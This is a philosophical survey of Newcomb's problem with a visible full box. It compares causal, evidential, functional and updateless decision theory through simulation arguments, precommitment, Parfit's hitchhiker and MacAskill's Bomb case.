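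Their theorems show that CDT permits the best policy, but it may also permit much worse ones. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations of the agent in front of a full Box B, follows the majority, and does the opposite by mistake 1% of the time. An agent whose policy is to two-box considers switching to one-boxing. If it is one of the simulated agents, the other two outvote it and switching achieves nothing. If it is the real agent, switching costs it $1,000. Under CDT it therefore keeps two-boxing, for an expected $11,000, even though it is more than 99% sure that it is in a simulation. CDT also permits the best policy, which for an agent that can randomise is to one-box on a full box all but about one time in 6,000, but it gives the agent no way to get there from the bad policy.

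FDT avoids this problem. When an FDT agent chooses its output for the observation "full", it sets the choices of all three simulated agents and the real one together. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent relying on the simulation argument can influence either the prediction or its physical act, but never both. Such an agent treats the other copies' choices as given, just as CDT treats the contents of an ordinary box.

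The method also has a limit. In some cases where the prediction changes abruptly with the agent's policy, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT reliably permit the best policy. Nozick's rule for the opaque problem creates such an abrupt change, since the predictor leaves Box B empty if the agent will choose by a random event. An agent certain to one-box finds the million, while an agent that uses a lottery with a 99.99% chance of one-boxing finds nothing. A predictor could not reliably tell these two agents apart by running finitely many simulations that each show one choice, and the methods of Cooper and colleagues all require the prediction to depend continuously on the policy.

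### Predictors that do not simulate

This argument assumes that the predictor runs something the agent could mistake for itself. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that any reliable predictor in the opaque problem must do this. Aaronson imagines a chooser who remembers a counsellor called Andrew and some candy bars from summer camp, counts 27 letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor has to know about the camp to forecast this choice. Since the agent could base its choice on any memory or feeling, Aaronson reasons that predicting the choice is as hard as predicting everything else about the agent. He defines anything that can do so as another instance of the agent.

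Commenters on the post doubted the first step. One replied that the predictor has to forecast only which box the agent picks, which might involve a small part of the brain. Another pointed out that people have limited computing power and can't base a choice on just anything. Aaronson answered that the predictor must capture whatever the choice might be sensitive to, and so must create another instance of the agent at least at the moment of choosing. That is plausible for the camp-counsellor chooser, but much less so for someone who decided years ago to one-box and never reconsiders. One commenter joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether the player had heard of it and agreed.

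The statistician Radford Neal, whom Cooper and colleagues credit with an early version of the simulation argument in 2006, has since argued that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes a predictor for the opaque problem that sorts people into categories using biographical details and crude brain measurements, then predicts from how often people in each category one-box. It needs to be right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time for EDT and CDT to disagree, and Neal thinks present-day methods could achieve this. Neal takes both boxes against such a predictor because the agent's choice and the prediction are linked only by shared causes, such as upbringing or genes.

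To support this, Neal imagines a predictor that makes the same forecast for everybody, based on whether most people one-box. Each player knows the size of the majority but not which choice it favors, so each treats their own choice as evidence about what the box contains. Yet everyone finds the same contents, and the two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than the one-boxers, so the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" doesn't count against two-boxing there. Neal argues that sorting people into finer categories doesn't change the reasoning.

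Neal argues that near-perfect prediction, by contrast, would require simulating the player's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which defines a mind by what it does rather than what it is made of, Neal argues that the simulation would be a conscious person who could not tell that they were simulated. In that case, Neal one-boxes on causal grounds. If the predictor combines several unreliable simulations, Neal finds that choosing at random may be best, as in the three-simulation game above.

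Neal's definition of the problem excludes visible boxes because it requires that the player not know the prediction. It also requires that the predictor seem equally reliable whichever act the player considers. A visible full box breaks that condition, because the prediction is then certainly right if the player one-boxes and certainly wrong if the player two-boxes. But the causal reasoning extends easily to visible boxes. A player who sees the million need not worry about being in a simulation if the predictor uses categories, and so should take both boxes, while the calculation with s applies if the predictor simulates thoughts.

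FDT could agree with Neal about both of these predictors, since a forecast based on hometown and schooling may not depend on the agent's decision function at all. The two approaches differ on a predictor that works out what the agent's reasoning will conclude without creating anyone who goes through that reasoning, as a programmer might read a short program and see what it will print. FDT still one-boxes, because the forecast depends on the same function as the act. The simulation argument gives a causal decision theorist no reason to one-box here, unless the agent should think it might be the forecast itself. Cooper and colleagues suggest one reason it should, which is that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act exactly as it does. The agent would then have to give some credence to being a line in the programmer's notes, which is harder to believe than that it might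 be a simulated person.

### Conscious simulations and real money

An agent that is sure simulations are never conscious could reason that it is conscious and therefore real, set s to zero, and take both boxes. An accurate simulation would reason the same way and take both, whether or not it was conscious, so against a perfect predictor the real agent would find Box B empty. The reasoning is still correct by CDT's standards, since a real agent that knows it is real gains $1,000 by two-boxing. But an FDT agent can be certain that it is conscious and real and still leave the $1,000, because its output on "full" is also the simulation's output.

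The calculation also assumed that a simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. Aaronson makes the same assumption explicitly, in reply to a comment. A simulated agent might not want this, because it will never spend the money and may stop existing once it has chosen. An agent that cares only about the observer it actually is has no reason to one-box for somebody else's benefit. But only a little concern is needed. At even credence, and if simulated dollars are worth nothing, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as a simulated agent values the real agent's money more than 1/999 as much as it would value its own.

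## Whether leaving the visible $1,000 is rational

If the predictor doesn't simulate anyone, a causal decision theorist has no reason to leave the $1,000, but an FDT agent leaves it anyway. Both believe that Box B holds a million dollars and that nothing they do now will cause it to empty, but they disagree about whether these facts are enough to determine what they should do.

### Who ends up richer

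Yudkowsky and Soares base most of their case on outcomes. Agents who would one-box on seeing a full box expect far more money than agents who would two-box. They argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were a different one that a loving parent would have to hide from her.

Two-boxers can give Lewis's reply, that the predictor pays people to be irrational. Meacham argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) that this reply shows only that CDT is consistent, since any theory classifies the acts it rejects as irrational. Meacham says that Gibbard and Harper went further and used the visible million to argue that getting rich is a bad test of a decision theory, because the people who get rich here follow a rule that looks crazy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the same facts that the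 rule isn't crazy.

FDT's defenders also point out that the predictor responds only to the act it predicts. Someone who would leave the $1,000 out of superstition also gets the million. The problem therefore differs from one in which agents are punished for the decision theory they follow. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), notes that in a world that burned FDT agents at the stake, a parent would hope their daughter followed any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma. They admit that they cannot yet define this class precisely.

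In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do best. If it means subjunctive dependence, a causal decision theorist will object that Newcomb's problem isn't fair either, because the payoff also depends on the box's contents, which the agent does not control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do best in many fair problems, but thinks it is tailored to FDT.

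Schwarz also questions the measure of success. Two-boxers get more among agents who see a full Box B, so one-boxers get more overall only if we also count how often each kind of agent sees a full box. An engineer building an agent should count that, and so may have good reason to build a one-boxer. For Schwarz, this shows that the disposition to one-box is worth having, but not that one-boxing is worth doing once the box is full. Schwarz would rather compare how theories perform across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but concedes that this test can't be proven better.

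Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, makes the claim about success precise by saying that UDT achieves the highest expected utility as judged by the prior that defines the problem. This measure is exact in any one-player game that can be drawn as a tree of moves, and unfair problems do not arise there because the tree cannot include a rule about which theory the agent follows. MacAskill objects that the prior is a poor guide, since someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has learned that they prefer hummus should choose hummus. Demski agrees, but UDT also recommends hummus, because the best policy by the prior is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This answers the sandwich example but not the two-boxer, who can accept that one-boxing is the better policy by the prior and still deny that the prior should guide the choice after the agent has looked.

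Updateless agents also do worse in some cases. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, describes a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, whom nobody can tell apart. Pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The UDT agents cooperate because most of their partners reason as they do, and the CDT agents defect and do better. One can reply that the CDT agents benefit from being mistaken for UDT agents. Even so, the outcomes here follow from the agents' acts, and CDT, the supposedly losing theory, still comes out ahead.

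### Commitments that nobody made

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-box if they knew about the game in advance. They reason that if binding oneself is rational, then so is predictably acting as though one had done so.

For CDT, the first step of the precommitment argument depends on when the prediction is made. Meacham describes a predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can cause that prediction, so a CDT agent with a perfect ability to bind itself would still take both boxes. An EDT agent would bind itself to one-box even then, as long as it hadn't seen the contents. The argument therefore shows that a CDT agent is inconsistent only if the agent could have acted before the prediction was made.

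The argument from information applies to EDT but not to CDT. An EDT agent would pay not to see into Box B, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it can see into them, so it would pay nothing to avoid looking.

Suppose an agent would have bound itself but never had the chance. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend the standard theories in such cases. They argue that if only agents that cannot bind themselves do badly, the fault lies in that inability and not in the theory. Meacham rejects this defence because an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem, so the defence shows only that the agent would have done well in another situation.

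Meacham offers "committal decision theory" as one alternative. The agent finds the strategy that was best by its initial beliefs and values, and follows it in its present situation, whether or not it ever committed to doing so. The evidential version one-boxes when it sees that Box B is full, which Meacham lists among the theory's counterintuitive results. Another involves an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but will probably drink if she goes. Under the theory she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she hasn't made the commitment that would have kept her from drinking.

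MacAskill would assess dispositions and acts separately. A causal decision theorist can say that it is best to be someone who one-boxes but that two-boxing is the better act, much as a utilitarian can say that people do the most good by following rules that occasionally produce the wrong act. Demski replies that the distinction doesn't remove the pressure to connect the two levels, because the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and those policies should select the best acts. Agents using CDT or EDT would choose to install FDT for many later problems, while agents using FDT would choose FDT again.

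The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, suspects that much of this dispute is verbal. Everyone agrees that it is good to be the sort of agent who one-boxes, and good to commit to it if one can. They disagree about whether to call the act itself "rational". The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) similarly treats the reason to one-box as something like cooperation with one's past self, outside decision theory proper, while keeping the same practical recommendations. This account may be easier to accept for someone who knew about the game beforehand than for someone who first hears the rules while looking at the full box.

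Carlsmith's larger worry is about which earlier standpoint an agent should judge the policy from. In the transparent problem, the natural standpoint seems to be that of someone who knows the rules but not what the boxes contain, but an actual agent may never have been in that position. Going back further may mean deferring to the beliefs of a child, or of someone not yet born, and Carlsmith has no account of where to stop.

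### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both boxes have the opposite reaction to Parfit's hitchhiker problem. An agent dying in the desert values survival at $1,000,000. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers a ride to the city if the agent agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival, but she cannot enforce the deal. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents keep the money. They know this beforehand, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

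Yudkowsky and Soares claim that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to one-boxing on a full box. The two problems correspond as follows, if we count the $1,000 the hitchhiker has in the bank.

| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor can provide | $1,000,000 in Box B | Survival, worth $1,000,000 |
| Condition for providing it | The agent would leave $1,000 on seeing Box B full | The agent would pay $1,000 on reaching the city |
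| What the agent knows when choosing | Box B is full | The agent is safe in the city |
| Agent gives up the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent keeps the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor expects the agent to keep it | $1,000 | $1,000, left in a dead agent's account |

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are influenced by the hitchhiker's story, which makes death vivid and has moral overtones. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But the moral difference may be a good reason to treat the two cases differently, since the hitchhiker made a promise to someone who then saved their life, while nobody promised the predictor anything. A CDT agent who minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 will pay the driver and take both boxes without inconsistency. Schwarz favours building agents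 of roughly this kind, who follow CDT and care about other people. They would still two-box in the transparent problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

Carlsmith would happily pay the driver, but agrees that promises and gratitude complicate the case. A cleaner version replaces the driver with a mean, unconscious machine that demands the agent burn the money in the street and destroys itself before the agent reaches the cash machine. Anyone who would pay a human rescuer but wouldn't burn the money is probably moved by the promise, and for them the comparison doesn't support one-boxing. Soares instead sees honour as a rough human substitute for the reasoning that FDT makes explicit.

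### Certain loss and the bomb

MacAskill's main objection is that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each option will pay should take the option that pays most. An agent that sees a full Box B and takes only that box violates the principle and gives up $1,000. The loss is greater in MacAskill's Bomb case.

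According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking a box that contains a bomb in the following case. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

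The same reasoning applies as with the visible million. An agent who would take Left even on seeing the bomb will almost certainly find no bomb and pay nothing, while one who would take Right will almost certainly find a bomb and pay $100. From the prior perspective, Left is better unless the agent would pay more than about $100 trillion trillion to avoid burning. People accept far greater risks of death for much less than $100.

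A one-boxer who sees a full Box B is in the usual situation for a one-boxer and leaves with $1 million. By contrast, a Left-taker in Bomb sees the bomb only because the predictor made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error, and she dies. Bomb is closer to the variant in which the predictor rewards agents who would leave the $1,000 even beside an empty box. Someone could reasonably find Left absurd and one-boxing on a full box acceptable, but they would need a rule that separates the two, and neither FDT nor Guaranteed Payoffs does.

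A commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it took Left because Left was free. A bomb in front of the real agent then means that the predictor erred, whatever the agent would do on seeing one, and UDT recommends Right. UDT recommends Left only if the simulation also saw a bomb. The commenter thinks the objection to UDT as a theory for humans works in that version. A selfish agent might reason that its choice won't matter to it if it is the simulation, and that Left will burn it if it is real. UDT cannot represent this preference because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Humans seem to have values of this kind, and they are the first item on Dai's 2023 list of open problems.

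Demski accepts taking Left and compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds, since the loss doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. But unlike the gambler, who can't take the bet back, the agent can still pay $100 and live. Demski answers that a decision problem has to include some account of how agents come to be in it, and that the account in Bomb makes seeing the bomb almost impossible for agents who take Left, though the agent in MacAskill's example is already facing it.

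Following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave an agent worse off on average. Suppose a predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin toss, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1, and either side can refuse to pay afterwards. The predictor will pay only if it expects that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing. The predictor expects this and won't pay if the agent wins, so the agent forgoes a bet worth 50 cents on average.

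Soares denies that FDT agents pass up guaranteed payoffs. The payoff of two-boxing is whatever the agent would get by doing it, which Soares thinks is probably $1,000, because an accurate predictor would have left the other box empty. Soares accepts that critics can legitimately call this claim about what would happen plainly false, but thinks they shouldn't say that the agent knowingly picks the smaller sum.

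Soares defends the claim by splitting the problem into the case where the predictor reasoned accurately and the case where it didn't. Everyone agrees that the agent should take both boxes in the second case, so any disagreement must be about the first, where nobody can see a full Box B and then take both. Carlsmith objects that an agent who already sees the million could take both boxes and thereby make the predictor wrong. Soares replies that this treats the predictor's accuracy as something the agent controls. The reply works only if the agent keeps the 99% figure it had before it looked, which an FDT agent does but an updating agent doesn't have to do.

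Carlsmith finds Guaranteed Payoffs attractive but not decisive, and warns people who one-box in the opaque case against relying on it. Suppose a great-grandfather left the boxes in an attic. His heir takes only the opaque box downstairs, opens it and finds the million, but can still go back for the $1,000. An heir who would go back was never a one-boxer, and a good predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

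### Whether the predictor computes the agent's function

All of FDT's answers assume that the forecast depends on the same function as the agent's choice. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical object computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign where an ordinary one shows a minus. The two machines compute different functions if the foreign sign means what ours does, but the same function in different notation if it means the reverse. The physical processes don't determine which description is right. MacAskill argues that whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm likewise depends on how we choose to read its outputs, and that FDT recommends one-boxing on one reading and two-boxing on another.

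One might reply that the notation makes no difference. A person who knows the foreign convention can predict either calculator, and if the sum had a different answer, both displays would change. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) likewise treats a person who predicts a calculator's answer as depending on the same function as the calculator. MacAskill anticipates this reply and expects the same problem to arise for any account of when one process depends on another's function. Most accounts of physical computation allow a single process to compute many functions. If part of the US economy happened to mirror the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

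Demski agrees that a good account must rule this out and that nobody has such an account. But the problem may not be unique to FDT. Anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations are running, for instance to say whether an animal is suffering. Demski also suggests that the dependences could be subjective, like the probabilities a Bayesian brings to a problem, but concedes that less indeterminacy would be better.

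MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice would have to change abruptly at some arbitrary point as a physical regularity becomes, in tiny steps, more like a predictor. Demski answers that every theory of expected utility switches its advice at some threshold. The comparison holds if dependence comes in degrees, because the two options are then nearly equal in value where the advice changes. If dependence is all or nothing, a trivial physical difference could change the calculated values by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

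The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes both main complaints, that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that its supposed recommendations are extremely implausible. The first complaint has less force in the transparent problem, where the story more or less specifies the dependence, than it does for people trying to use the theory. Dai points out that humans can't read their own source code, as UDT's agent can, and asks how they are supposed to reason about correlations between their decisions and other people's. By 2023 Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, with most of these problems "wide open", and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.
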